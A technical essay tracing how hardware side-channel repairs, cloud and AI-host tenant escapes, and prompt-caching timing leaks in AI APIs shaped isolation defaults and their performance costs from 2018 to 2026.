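On 22 January 2018 Intel told computer makers and cloud companies to stop installing its first firmware update because it was causing some machines to restart unexpectedly.

Cloud companies had to repair the hypervisors on their hosts while customers' work was running. Google moved many virtual machines to repaired hosts without stopping them. Microsoft had planned to restart customers' Azure machines later in January, but began on 3 January because the flaws became public early. Customers then had to update the kernels inside their own virtual machines. Gregg counted four possible sources of slowdown for a cloud customer: KPTI and the changes to firmware, the hypervisor and the compiler.

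Kocher and colleagues called all such software and firmware repairs stop-gaps. They argued that hiding speculative reads from the cache would not be enough, because speculation can also affect the timing of arithmetic, the memory bus and other shared parts. A lasting solution would need processors with clear rules about what information they may reveal.

### Two tenants on one core

Later discoveries made Percival's advice relevant again. In August 2018, Intel and several research teams announced L1TF, also known as Foreshadow. When a page-table entry was marked absent, affected Intel processors could still speculatively use the physical address in it. Data at that address could leak if it was in the L1, the core's smallest cache. A virtual machine controls its own page tables, so a hostile one could point them at memory belonging to the host or another customer.

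A hypervisor could clear the L1 cache before starting a virtual machine. This worked when customers took turns on a core, but not when multithreading let two of them use it at once, because one could refill the cache while the other was attacking.

A group of leaks called microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), revealed in May 2019, exposed fragments of data passing through small buffers inside an Intel core. *Fallout* (2019), one of the papers describing them, showed that an ordinary program could recover data the kernel had just written. New firmware let the kernel clear the buffers when it switched between programs, but this again did not separate two programs running on the core at the same time.

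The remaining options were to turn multithreading off or to control who shared a core. OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, turned multithreading off by default on Intel processors in June 2018, two months before L1TF became public. Its developers expected more leaks of this kind and doubted that multithreading helped many programs. Google turned it off by default in ChromeOS 74, in May 2019, in response to MDS.

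Most systems did not go that far. Apple left multithreading on and told Mac users who wanted full protection from MDS that they could lose up to 40% of their speed. Linux also left it on by default and gave administrators an option to disable it. Some workloads could lose much more than the 15% that Kleen had refused to give up in 2005.

Core scheduling keeps much of the benefit of simultaneous multithreading by letting two threads share a core only if they belong to the same trusted group, which in a hypervisor usually means the same virtual machine. If customer A's machine has one thread ready to run and customer B's has another, the scheduler gives them separate cores or makes them take turns. Two threads from A's machine can share a core. Performance is lost when half a core stays idle because no other thread from the same group is ready to run.

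Percival had described this arrangement in 2005 but recommended leaving it for later, because checking privileges correctly would be complicated. Microsoft made core scheduling the default for virtual machines in Windows Server 2019. The official Linux kernel gained it only in 2021, and administrators had to set up the groups of programs that could share a core. Even with core scheduling, the system must clear the L1 cache and internal buffers when a core passes from one customer to another.

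### Separating websites in Chrome

Browsers run code from strangers every time someone opens a web page. Before 2018, Chrome often put several sites in one process, particularly when a page included advertisements or other outside content. Chrome's checks stopped one site's script from reading another's data, but a Spectre attack could use speculative execution to bypass those checks within the process.

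Browser makers first made their clocks less precise, so that scripts could not easily tell a fast memory read from a slow one. They also disabled a feature that let two threads of a web page share memory. Percival had explained in 2005 that if one thread continually increases a number in shared memory, another can use the number as a clock. These measures slowed attacks but left the secret data in the process.

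Site Isolation gave each website its own process in Chrome. A hostile script's speculative reads would reach mainly the data of the site it ran on, while the operating system protected data from other sites. Google had worked on the feature for years as a defence against ordinary browser flaws, and had offered it as an option shortly before Spectre became public. By July 2018, it was on for 99% of Chrome's desktop users.

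Site Isolation's extra processes increased memory use by about 10 to 13% in real use, according to Google. On Android, where memory was scarcer, Google introduced a limited version in 2019. It isolated only sites where users entered passwords, and only on phones with at least 2 gigabytes of memory, which reduced the increase to about 3 to 5%. Site Isolation was clearly a re-tightening because it changed the default and remained in place even though it increased memory use.

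### Why vendors acted without a known attack

Vendors were not responding to known thefts when they released the repairs, and nobody had publicly documented a large-scale attack through any of these leaks. Attacks could have gone unnoticed, though, because an attack that only reads memory leaves little trace in ordinary security logs.

Google's Project Zero told the main processor makers about the flaws in June 2017. Researchers had shown that the attacks worked, and the makers prepared repairs before the details were due to be published in January 2018. Researchers at Project Zero and in Austria and Germany had found Meltdown independently, so criminals or intelligence agencies might find it too. Delaying the repairs past publication would have left customers exposed to an attack that anyone could read about.

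Telling application developers to fix their own code no longer worked. OpenSSL could change how it used a key, but no change to Firefox could stop Meltdown from reading its passwords. Cloud companies needed a fix even more urgently, because they sold strangers space on the same machines and promised to keep each customer isolated from the others.

The size of the slowdown affected what vendors would do. They adopted KPTI, which slowed most programs only a little, and rejected turning off out-of-order execution. Many left multithreading on because disabling it could slow programs substantially. KPTI became the default on affected processors while the slowdown was still noticeable, and it remained the default after the alarm had passed, although some operators later turned it off to recover speed. This fits the idea of a cycle better than the idea that people add isolation only once it causes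 almost no slowdown.

Attitudes before the announcement support this reading. In November 2017, when KAISER's only public purpose was still to hide the kernel's location, its developers gave 5% as a typical slowdown. A commenter on the Linux news site LWN objected that this was too much (sorokin, 2017, *KAISER*). Two months later, major operating systems were getting the same kind of protection in emergency updates.

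## Winning back the lost speed, 2018 to 2026

Linux developers began taking back some of the lost speed before the first anniversary of Meltdown and Spectre, starting with a protection they had just added to close a gap in the earlier Spectre repairs. A processor command called IBPB clears the record of past branch destinations, and the kernel can use it when a core switches between programs that don't trust each other. With simultaneous multithreading, however, two programs run on a core at once and share that record, so one can plant false predictions for the other between clearings. Intel offered a processor mode called STIBP that was supposed to prevent this (Corbet, 2018, *Taming STIBP*).

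### A default that lasted a few weeks

The developers turned STIBP on for every program in the unfinished Linux 4.20 and copied the change into updates for four older versions already in use. Reports of slower computers soon followed. On 18 November, Torvalds (2018) complained in *STIBP by default.. Revert?* that nobody had mentioned the size of the slowdown, which he put at 50% on some workloads. Jiri Kosina, who had worked on the change, told Torvalds that his own benchmarks had been too noisy to settle the matter and recalled published losses of 3% to 20%.

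Intel said STIBP kept one thread from controlling the other's predictions. Torvalds, quoted by Corbet, said the processors of the time did this by not predicting branches with variable destinations at all, which made STIBP "a 'go really slow' mode".

Torvalds argued that people who worried about such attacks had already turned multithreading off, which apparently slowed these workloads less than STIBP did. He thought everyone else should get a default that didn't ruin performance, as they had for the L1TF flaw that summer. His comparison of the two remedies was reasonable, but it didn't help people who had multithreading on only because it was the default on their computers.

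Torvalds wanted to keep the code but stop enabling it by default. Tim Chen of Intel told him that a replacement was ready. It would apply STIBP only to programs that asked for it or that barred other programs from inspecting their memory, such as the remote login service sshd. By 29 November the developers had removed the change from three of the four older versions. The fourth, 4.18, kept it because it no longer received updates.

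The version that went into Linux 4.20 in early December covered programs that requested protection and, automatically, those that used seccomp, a Linux feature that limits which system calls a process may make. Browsers and containers use seccomp to build sandboxes. Phoronix's *Reworked STIBP Code Lands In Linux 4.20 To Fix The Performance* reported tests in which the lost speed came back.

The original STIBP default therefore doesn't count as a re-tightening, because developers dropped it after the first complaints. KPTI also slowed programs down, but they kept it despite complaints. They probably treated the two differently because STIBP slowed some programs far more and closed only one of several leaks between threads on a core. The dispute also led Ingo Molnar, another senior Linux developer, to promise that he would demand performance measurements before accepting any more such repairs.

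### Less protection for sandboxes

The automatic protection for seccomp programs lasted three years. It included STIBP and a second setting, SSBD, which protects against a flaw called Speculative Store Bypass, where a processor reads an old value from memory because it wrongly predicted that a recent write went to a different address. SSBD turns off this prediction, which slows programs considerably.

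In November 2020, Arcangeli (2020), an engineer at Red Hat, proposed giving both protections only to programs that requested them. Much of the argument rested on MDS, the group of leaks announced in 2019. When multithreading was on, a hostile program in a sandbox could use MDS to steal data from the other thread even with STIBP active. Turning multithreading off removed the other thread, which left STIBP with nothing to do. Arcangeli therefore called the automatic setting "window dressing". The most widely used container tools had already opted out of it.

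Arcangeli also argued that the stricter default made cloud customers less safe. Once a customer's kernel turned these protections on, every exit from the virtual machine to the hypervisor became slower. Most cloud companies avoided this by hiding the controls from customers, who then couldn't use IBPB either. Arcangeli named Google as the exception.

Linux adopted the proposal in version 5.16, released in January 2022. Kees Cook, who maintains seccomp, wrote in the note to Torvalds's *Merge tag 'seccomp-v5.16-rc1'* that system owners had had enough time to adjust their own defences. In October, however, Cascardo (2022), in *NACK*, declined to rush the change into Ubuntu's long-term releases because nobody had checked whether two of Ubuntu's own tools, snapd and LXD, would request the protection they needed. On the forum of Whonix, a privacy-focused operating system, a participant in the thread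 *spectre / meltdown mitigation defaults changed* wrote that the project set the strictest option for all programs anyway and could accept the slowdown.

This change did weaken protection, but the case for it was stronger than the lost speed alone, since the old default protected against an attacker who had an easier route.

Optional protection can also fail without anyone noticing. Singh (2023) submitted a fix for a mistake in the kernel's logic. On systems that used a particular older Spectre repair, the kernel treated STIBP as unnecessary and would not turn it on. But that repair stopped working each time the processor returned from the kernel to an ordinary program, so programs that needed STIBP ran without it.

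### One switch for every repair

By early 2019 Linux had a separate setting for each leak, and often a different one for each type of processor. Poimboeuf (2019), in *cpu/speculation*, proposed a single option with three values, for three kinds of user:

- *mitigations=off* turns off every optional repair, for people who want all the speed.
- *mitigations=auto*, the default, keeps the repairs but leaves multithreading on even where it is unsafe.
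- *mitigations=auto,nosmt* also turns multithreading off where a repair requires it.

Linux 5.2 added the "mitigations=" option, as reported in Phoronix's *Spectre/Meltdown Mitigations Can Now Be Toggled With Convenient "mitigations=" Option*. The default did not change, but administrators could now turn off the protections, and avoid the slowdown they caused, without knowing about individual vulnerabilities such as L1TF.

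A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025) reported keeping the protections on a laptop used for browsing and programming, but turning them off on several powerful home computers that designed and ran models and had no Internet access. The commenter said some of those machines became up to 30% faster. This single anecdote doesn't show how common the practice is, but the reasoning is sound, because an attack through speculative execution needs hostile code on the machine.

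### How much of the slowdown came from the repairs?

In *An analysis of performance evolution of Linux's core operations*, Ren, Stumm and colleagues tried to separate the effects of Meltdown and Spectre from the other causes of slowdowns around 2018. They built LEBench, a set of tests for the 13 kernel operations that mattered most to several popular applications, and ran it on 36 versions of Linux, from 3.0 to 4.20. They used the same server for every version, with 128 GB of memory and a 2.4 GHz Intel Xeon processor that predated the discovery of the two flaws. Whenever an operation slowed down, they found the change responsible, disabled it and looked for the next one.

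Eleven changes accounted for most of the slowdowns, and only two were fixes for Meltdown and Spectre. Two others were security measures against faults in the kernel's own code. Four were new features, including the memory accounting that containers need, which in an early version slowed one operation by 81%. The other three were configuration problems. One was a setting turned on by mistake, which slowed all the tests by an average of 50% and stayed on for more than 11 months. With all eleven changes disabled, the database Redis ran up to 56% faster and the web servers Apache and Nginx about a third faster.

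Ren and Stumm's group also showed that some of the lost speed could be recovered without giving up any protection. Retpoline, a repair for Spectre, adds about 30 to 35 cycles to each branch with a variable destination. A test of *select*, a system call that checks whether files or network connections are ready, executed 31 of these branches, so retpoline added roughly 1,000 cycles and made the call 68% slower. Nearly all of the branches came from three places in the code where the kernel looked up which function to run for each type of file. The group added explicit checks for the most common types, each followed by a branch with a fixed destination, which this form of Spectre can't exploit. This reduced the slowdown to 5.7%.

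### What newer processors fixed

Working with Adam Belay and Frans Kaashoek at MIT, Behrens (2022) studied the same question across hardware in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*. The study covered five Intel processors, from Broadwell (2014) to Ice Lake Server (2021), and three AMD processors, from 2017 to 2020. Behrens compared each machine with itself, first with Linux's default repairs on and then with the repairs turned off one after another. Comparing raw speeds between machines would have revealed little because they ranged from 2 cores to 32.

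| Test | What it exercises | Slowdown from default repairs |
|---|---|---|
| LEBench | Calls to the Linux kernel | Over 30% on older Intel processors, under 3% on the newest |
| Octane 2 in Firefox | JavaScript in a browser | 15 to 25%, with no clear improvement |
| LEBench in a virtual machine | A cloud customer's program, with repairs on the host | Within 3% either way |
| File tests on a simulated disk | Exits from a virtual machine to the hypervisor | Median under 2% |
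| Three PARSEC programs | Long calculations | Usually within 0.5% either way |

Performance on LEBench improved mostly because newer processors no longer needed certain fixes. Only Broadwell and Skylake, the two oldest Intel models tested, needed separate page tables to protect against Meltdown. Later Intel models were immune, so they kept the isolation without the slowdown.

Virtual machines lost little speed even on old hardware, because they crossed the isolation boundary less often. The disk tests exited the virtual machine only tens of thousands of times per second, while LEBench made millions of system calls per second.

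Browsers did not benefit in the same way, because the newest processors were still vulnerable to the attacks that affect browsers. Before JavaScript reads an item from a list, Firefox inserts an instruction that changes the item's position to zero if it lies outside the list. The processor then has to wait for the list's length before it can fetch the item. Each check takes very little time, but the Octane 2 benchmark performs many millions of them. Defenses against this form of Spectre accounted for about half of the browser's slowdown. Part of the rest came from SSBD, which Linux applied to Firefox automatically until Linux 5.16. Firefox did not request SSBD itself at the time of the study, so users of the newer kernel gained speed by losing that protection.

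The LEBench figures also make the older machines look slightly better than they should. Linux left multithreading on even on the three processors exposed to MDS, so the table leaves out the slowdown from turning it off.

*This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) drew a gloomier conclusion from the same split between the two families of leaks. Meltdown and its relatives had proved manageable, while Spectre and other attacks on prediction had resisted most countermeasures. Randal complained that people still favoured older repairs that were slow and gave limited protection, and expected each new discovery to add another layer of them. Behrens was more optimistic because, for each new leak found in the three years since 2018, designers had quickly fixed the hardware or developers had found a software repair with little overhead.

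### Gaining speed through more separation

Behrens's thesis also presents Ward, an experimental kernel that recovered up to half of the lost time on older processors by adding more isolation. An ordinary kernel keeps nearly everything in its page tables while it works, so it must take precautions against leaking any of it. Ward gives each process a limited version of the kernel, whose page tables contain only that process's memory and the kernel's records about it. Many system calls need nothing else. Ward handles these in the limited version and skips most of the slow precautions, because there is no other process's data to leak. It switches to the full kernel only when a call needs more.

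Ward's protection depends on the assumption that processors can't speculatively use memory that is missing from the current and earlier page tables. It would fail on any processor that can.

Address space isolation (ASI) applies a similar idea to ordinary Linux. It keeps sensitive data out of the kernel's page tables while the kernel does routine work. *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, a 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference talk, argued for including it in the official kernel because full precautions against leaks such as L1TF and MDS would slow a hypervisor too much to be practical.

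Browser makers made a similar trade-off with memory shared between threads, which helps programs such as games and video editors run much better. They had disabled it in early 2018 because scripts could use it as a clock. Chrome restored it on desktop computers in mid-2018, once Site Isolation was on. Firefox restored it in July 2020, but only for pages that accepted two further restrictions, which Chrome also required on desktop computers from July 2021.

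To qualify, a website has to cut its page off from windows that belong to other sites and refuse outside images, scripts and frames unless their owners have agreed to let them load. The browser can then run the page in a process that contains little data worth stealing, so a precise clock does much less harm. This is inconvenient for website owners, because advertisements and embedded videos from companies that haven't agreed won't load. Many pages have no use for shared memory, so they don't need to make the change.

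### Choosing protections by threat

Linux adopted a related approach in 2025, leaving the choice to each machine's operator. According to AMD's slides, *X86 Attack Vector Controls* (2024), the kernel dealt with about 15 speculation flaws, and few people understood them or knew when to worry. AMD's engineers proposed asking administrators who might attack whom on their machine, which they could answer. Linux 6.17 groups the fixes by five such routes of attack.

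| Route | Example | When an operator might drop the protection | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to kernel | A program reads the kernel's data | No untrusted programs run on the machine | On |
| User to user | A program reads another program's data | No untrusted programs run on the machine | On |
| Guest to host | A virtual machine reads the hypervisor's data | No untrusted virtual machines run on it | On if KVM is present |
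| Guest to guest | A virtual machine reads another's data | No untrusted virtual machines, or only one | On if KVM is present |
| Cross-thread | A program spies on the other thread of its core | Core scheduling already keeps strangers apart | On, but multithreading stays enabled |

A company whose server runs only its own database could turn off protection for the two user routes and keep the rest. When researchers find a new leak, the kernel's developers assign the fix to the relevant routes, so the company's choice still applies after an update. However, the Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* explains that an operator who wants to protect programs from each other must also protect the kernel from them, because the kernel's page tables cover all of physical memory.

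The harder problem is knowing whether a server will run untrusted code. An attacker who breaks into the company's database through an ordinary flaw can run hostile code on a server whose operator expected none. The operator would then have removed protections that the server turned out to need. This may be a small worry for a machine that only does calculations for one team, because the attacker would already have most of what the machine contains.

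Kaplan (2025), who wrote the change at AMD, kept the existing defaults, except that Linux now leaves out the virtual-machine protections on kernels without KVM. As with *mitigations=off*, most users saw no difference unless they changed the settings.

### Intel graphics in Ubuntu

In 2025 Canonical did change a default, deciding with Intel to ship Intel's Compute Runtime in Ubuntu without the runtime's own protections against Spectre. The runtime lets programs use an Intel graphics processor for general calculations, and Canonical told users to expect gains of up to 20%. Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance* reports that the change was likely to be ready for Ubuntu 25.10 and applied only to the runtime. The kernel's own protections stayed on, and games would probably run no faster.

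Canonical reasoned that the kernel already dealt with Spectre and that the software would warn anyone running a modified kernel without those fixes. It admitted that the change might expose an unknown weakness. Security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with the decision in Schneier on Security, because such attacks are hard to carry out and attackers have much easier methods. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter there, objected that this judgement assumes researchers have already found all the serious attacks of this kind. He recalled predicting in 2018 that discoveries would continue for years, which they did. Still, Canonical removed only a second layer of protection and kept the first, so the risk is much smaller than the headlines suggested.

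### New leaks from old flaws

Two attacks published in September 2025 lent some support to Robinson's objection. One of them, L1TF Reloaded, came from researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and revived the 2018 flaw on older Intel processors that cloud companies still used. A hostile virtual machine first tricked the host's kernel into speculatively loading chosen data into the L1 cache, as in Spectre, and then read the data there through L1TF. Each flaw alone seemed to be under control. On Google's cloud, the researchers combined them to steal a web server's private key from another virtual machine on the same host, and Google paid them a bounty of $151,515. On Amazon's cloud, they read some of the hypervisor's data but not other customers', because Amazon's hypervisor kept customers' memory out of its page tables. Ward and address space isolation rely on the same principle, which here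 protected customers' data from an attack its designers had not seen.

The other attack, VMScape, came from ETH Zurich. Processor makers had separated a virtual machine's branch predictions from those of the host's kernel, but not completely from those of the ordinary host program that simulates devices, such as QEMU. A virtual machine could mislead QEMU's predictions and make QEMU leak memory. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that this could expose cryptographic keys. The attack worked on unmodified hypervisors, at about 32 bytes per second according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*. At that rate, an attacker who knew where to look could copy a 32-byte key in one second, but copying a gigabyte of memory would take almost a year.

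Linux fixes VMSCAPE by clearing the branch predictions after a virtual machine has run and before QEMU continues. The typical slowdown is about 1%, according to Linux Adictos. A slowdown that small gave developers little reason to repeat the argument over STIBP. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* describes alternatives that may be faster on some Intel processors.

Some newer processors still need this repair. *VMSCAPE*, a page in the Linux 7.2 kernel documentation, still lists AMD's Zen processors as affected, along with several Intel generations that include parts from Alder Lake onwards. According to the page, a program inside a virtual machine may be able to use QEMU to attack that machine's own kernel, even if QEMU holds no secrets.

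## Leaks between customers of shared clouds and AI services, 2021 to 2026

L1TF Reloaded and VMScape crossed boundaries inside a single physical machine. Between 2021 and 2026, other researchers reached cloud customers' data through shared services around the virtual machines, without attacking the processor or the hypervisor.

A cloud service's control system is the software that creates each customer's separate environment, restarts it and passes commands to it. Because the control system needs access to every environment, it holds credentials (keys, certificates and tokens) that work for many customers. Anyone who obtains one of these credentials can log in as the provider would, without exploiting a flaw in a kernel or hypervisor.

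### Azure's databases and containers

Cosmos DB is a database service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In 2019 Microsoft added notebooks, which let customers analyse and chart their data with small programs, and from February 2021 it turned them on for every new database. The notebooks ran in containers on shared machines. In August 2021 Nir Ohfeld and Sagi Tzadik, researchers at the security company Wiz, got past the restrictions on their own notebook and obtained certificates that belonged to the service's control system.

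According to Wiz's *ChaosDB explained*, the control system in one region managed more than 500 databases and stored their primary keys, which one of the certificates could decrypt. A primary key lets its holder read, change or delete everything in a database until the customer replaces the key. Another certificate gave access to the control systems of several regions.

Microsoft turned the notebooks off within 48 hours of the report and told more than 30% of Cosmos DB's customers to replace their keys. Microsoft's *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) states that neither outsiders nor the researchers had accessed customer data. Wiz objected in *ChaosDB* that Microsoft had warned only customers exposed during about a week of research, although the flaw had existed for at least several months. Microsoft searched its logs for similar earlier activity,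 but outsiders could not check those logs. Nobody has shown that any customer suffered harm.

A month later Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, disclosed a flaw in Azure Container Instances, which runs containers for customers who don't want to manage servers. Each customer had a separate virtual machine, but one installation of Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, controlled about 120 of them.

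Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape* reports that the service still used a version of runc from 2016, which had the container flaw that runc's developers announced in 2019. An attacker who used the flaw to escape from a container reached only a virtual machine with no other customers in it, as Microsoft had intended. But the control system sometimes sent that virtual machine a token valid for the whole installation. The attacker could use the token to run code in about 100 other containers and steal the secrets stored there.

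Microsoft stopped sending the token and closed a second route that Unit 42 found afterwards. Unit 42 knew of no real attacks. Microsoft's *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerability in Azure Container Instances Service* (2021) says the company found no unauthorised access to customer data. Microsoft advised customers who might have been exposed to revoke their credentials as a precaution.

The virtual machines in Azurescape worked as intended, so a stronger hypervisor would not have helped. The repair removed a token that the receiving machine did not need, which makes it better engineering rather than a tightening of isolation. Turning off the notebooks took a feature away from customers, but Microsoft was already planning a redesign.

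Cosmos DB exposed its customers again four years later. In November 2025, Wiz told Microsoft that Wiz researchers had escaped from the restricted environment that ran one type of database query and had reached a service shared by many customers. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* (2026) describes a single key, available to that service, that could retrieve the primary key of any Cosmos DB account in any region, including those behind Microsoft's Teams and Copilot. Customers who had cut their databases off from the public internet were also exposed, because the same service enforced that separation.

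Microsoft blocked the entry point within 48 hours, then spent about eight months, until July 2026, replacing the design and eliminating the key. It found no sign that anyone except the researchers had used the flaw. A master key is convenient for a provider because it lets any server handle any customer's request, but Microsoft says the service stayed as fast without it.

### Companies that run other people's models

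In 2024 Wiz found similar weaknesses at three companies that host AI models: Hugging Face, where people publish and run models; Replicate, which runs models for paying customers; and the German business software company SAP, in its AI Core service. A model file can contain code that runs when a computer loads it, so Wiz compared using an untrusted model to adding untrusted code to one's own program.

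TechTarget reports that the researchers uploaded malicious models, escaped from their containers and moved into other parts of the services. On Hugging Face, they reached other customers' data and models. TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues* reports that they could also have altered other people's models through a poorly protected store of container files. At SAP, they bypassed a network control and entered an internal network. SC Media's *SAP AI Core flaws show risks of training AI in shared environments* reports that SAP fixed the flaws in May 2024, before Wiz published them.

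Wiz's *SAPwned* argues that AI hosts are especially prone to these flaws because their business is to run customers' code. Amazon's Lambda also runs customers' code but gives every function its own virtual machine, so this can't be the whole explanation. Wiz also told TechRadar that AI hosts were growing faster than any earlier industry, which may have left them little time to build stronger boundaries between customers.

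Hugging Face worked with Wiz on repairs, and the two companies recommended strict access controls and regular monitoring. These measures make an escape harder to carry out or easier to notice, but they leave the shared kernel in place. Wiz's work was a demonstration, but in June 2024 Hugging Face detected suspicious activity in Spaces, the part of its site that runs users' applications, and had to reset keys and tokens. It suffered a separate intrusion in 2026.

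### Dividing a graphics processor

Most AI models run on graphics processors, which a container needs extra software to use. NVIDIA, the largest maker of these processors, supplies a Container Toolkit that connects containers to the host's graphics driver. The toolkit has administrator rights on the host, so a flaw in it can give a malicious container control of the machine. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) lists the toolkit among the AI products in which Wiz has found vulnerabilities. NVIDIA fixed one such flaw in September 2024, had to correct that fix in early 2025, and fixed another serious flaw in July 2025.

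On a host that ran several customers' containers, any of these flaws could have exposed every customer. If each customer had a separate virtual machine, the attacker would have taken over only their own, as in the first stage of Azurescape. But a graphics processor is harder to fit into a small virtual machine than a disk or a network card, because it is one of the most complicated devices, and Firecracker got its speed and safety partly by leaving such devices out.

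Designers built graphics processors to spread one large job over thousands of arithmetic units that share memory and caches. When a graphics processor switches between programs, it may have to save many megabytes of working data, far more than an ordinary processor's registers hold. The driver or the hardware must make sure that the next customer cannot read data left by the previous one. Every program that shares the processor also sends its work through the driver, which is a large body of privileged code.

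The simplest safe arrangement is to give each customer a whole processor, but this wastes capacity if the customer's model is small. Letting customers take turns on one processor uses it better but relies heavily on the driver to keep them apart. Since 2020, some NVIDIA data-centre processors can also be divided into as many as seven parts, each with its own arithmetic units, memory and share of the cache. The parts are fixed in size, so a busy customer cannot use a neighbour's idle units. The Multics scheduler had involved the same choice between a leak and idle time.

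### How prompt caching works

Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem by running their own models and letting customers send only text, so no customer's code runs on the graphics processor. Customers can still affect each other through prompt caching, in which the server keeps the results of its work on one prompt and reuses them for another.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It must process the whole prompt before producing the first word of its answer. For each token it computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which in ordinary chat models depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 4,000 tokens, the server can compute the keys and values for those tokens once and use them for both prompts.

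To find matching beginnings, a server divides each prompt into blocks and gives each block a label. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) sets out the usual rule:

first label = H(first block)

each later label = H(previous label, next block)

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. The server looks up the labels in order until it reaches one it has not stored. Because each label includes the one before it, changing the first word changes every label that follows. The labels depend only on the text, so they don't show which customer sent it. Operators can add a salt, a value specific to each customer, to the first label. Labels from customers with different salts then never match, even for identical text.

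According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, caching can cut the wait for the first token by up to 80% and the price of input by up to 90%. Agents benefit most because they resend their instructions and the whole conversation to the model at every step. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a member of the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as saying that they built the entire product around caching and declared an incident whenever too few requests reused earlier work.

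The same speed-up reveals that somebody has recently sent a particular text. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) measured that reusing 1,024 tokens saved 68 milliseconds on a server with one graphics processor, and reusing 4,096 saved about 300. Suppose everything else, including the network, takes 100 to 200 milliseconds. If nobody has sent a 4,096-token contract before, the answer starts after 400 to 500 milliseconds. If another customer has just sent it, the answer starts after 100 to 200, so one measurement is enough to tell the two cases apart.

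Short pieces of text are much harder to detect this way because, at the same rate, a block of 16 tokens saves only about 1 millisecond, which normal timing variation would hide. An attacker can therefore confirm that someone has sent a long document the attacker already has more easily than read an unknown prompt word by word.

### The audit of 2024

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers for this leak in September and early October 2024. It used prompts of 5,000 random letters so that nobody else could have sent the same text. To produce a match, one account sent a prompt, then a second account sent one with the same first 95%. To produce a miss, an account sent a new random prompt. The study collected 250 response times for matches and 250 for misses.

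Gu and colleagues compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if the server had started answering 90% of the expected matches within 200 milliseconds but only 4% of the misses, the gap there would be 86 percentage points. The test gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the server were not caching. They reported caching only when this probability was below about one in 100 million, so a slow network was very unlikely to cause a false positive.

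Researchers tested 17 AI providers for prompt caching, first within a single account, then between two accounts in one organisation where the provider allowed this, and finally between two unconnected accounts. They found caching at 8 providers, 7 of which shared it between unconnected customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this sharing affected a model that turns text into numbers for search. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared cached prompts only within an organisation.

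Gu and colleagues told the providers about the leaks in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publication. At least five made changes, including ending the sharing between organisations and correcting their documentation. OpenAI closed the leak in its search model. Ending the sharing was a re-tightening, because it changed the default and gave up some reuse. As with Meltdown, a demonstration and a publication date were enough to prompt changes, without any known theft.

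The danger at the time was modest. The team could not recover unknown prompts, partly because every guess also entered the cache and could later be mistaken for the victim's text. An attacker who already had a text could still have learned something valuable by testing for it, such as whether anyone was using a leaked set of confidential instructions.

### Who shares a cache in 2026

By 2026 the main providers limited each cache to one customer's organisation or a smaller unit. OpenAI promised not to share caches between organisations when it announced the feature in *API prompt caching*. Anthropic's earlier guide, *Prompt Caching (beta)*, also described caches as separate for each organisation, and Anthropic later narrowed the limit on its own service to a workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) say in *KeyPooling* that Anthropic's models still share caches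 across an organisation when customers use them through Amazon or Google, but Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* gives a narrower limit of a single project.

| Service | Who can reuse a customer's cached text |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The same organisation |
| Anthropic, direct | The same workspace |
| Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock | The same organisation |
| Anthropic's models on Google Cloud | The same organisation (Sun and colleagues) or project (Google Cloud) |
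| DeepSeek | The same user, in the 2024 audit |
| vLLM, a program for running models on one's own servers | Everyone on the server, unless the operator adds salts |

OpenAI turns caching on by default for supported models. Anthropic's customers have to turn caching on, although Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a setting that then manages it automatically.

These limits protect customers only if the provider can tell them apart. Many people reach models through resellers, which give each customer a separate account but often send everyone's requests through a single provider account. Sun and colleagues tested five open-source programs that resellers use, and none gave customers separate provider accounts by default. With both OpenAI and Anthropic, when two customers shared a provider account, the second could tell that the first had already sent the same text. The second customer did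 not need to time responses, because the provider reports how many input tokens came from the cache.

OpenRouter, a large reseller, says it handles more than 200 trillion tokens a month. In one comparison on OpenRouter, a second account reused the first account's text in all five trials when both used OpenRouter's own credentials, and in none when each supplied its own key. Sun and colleagues then tested 28 popular models on OpenRouter and found reuse between accounts on 12, which carried 33.7% of the token volume for the models they considered. They used only their own accounts and made-up text, so the results show how common the weakness is but not whether anyone has exploited it.

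They also recovered a text they did not already have, which the 2024 audit had not done. The text was eight words long, with four known possibilities for each word, and the experiment took 258 requests. With 2,048 possibilities for each word, the same procedure would have needed 98,370 requests. A stranger's free-form prompt would be even harder to recover, though a form with a few unknown fields might not be.

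Resellers can't always fix this by opening more accounts. OpenAI does not let customers simply buy additional organisations, and Anthropic limits each organisation to 100 workspaces. A reseller with one Anthropic organisation and more than 100 customers must put some customers in the same workspace.

### What separate caches cost

Keeping caches separate reduces reuse most for customers who send few requests. Suppose 100 customers use the same agent, with the same long instructions, and each sends one request before the stored copy of the instructions expires. With a shared cache, 99 of the 100 requests reuse the copy. With separate caches, none do. If each customer sends ten requests in that time, 99.9% of requests reuse a stored copy with a shared cache, and 90% do with separate ones.

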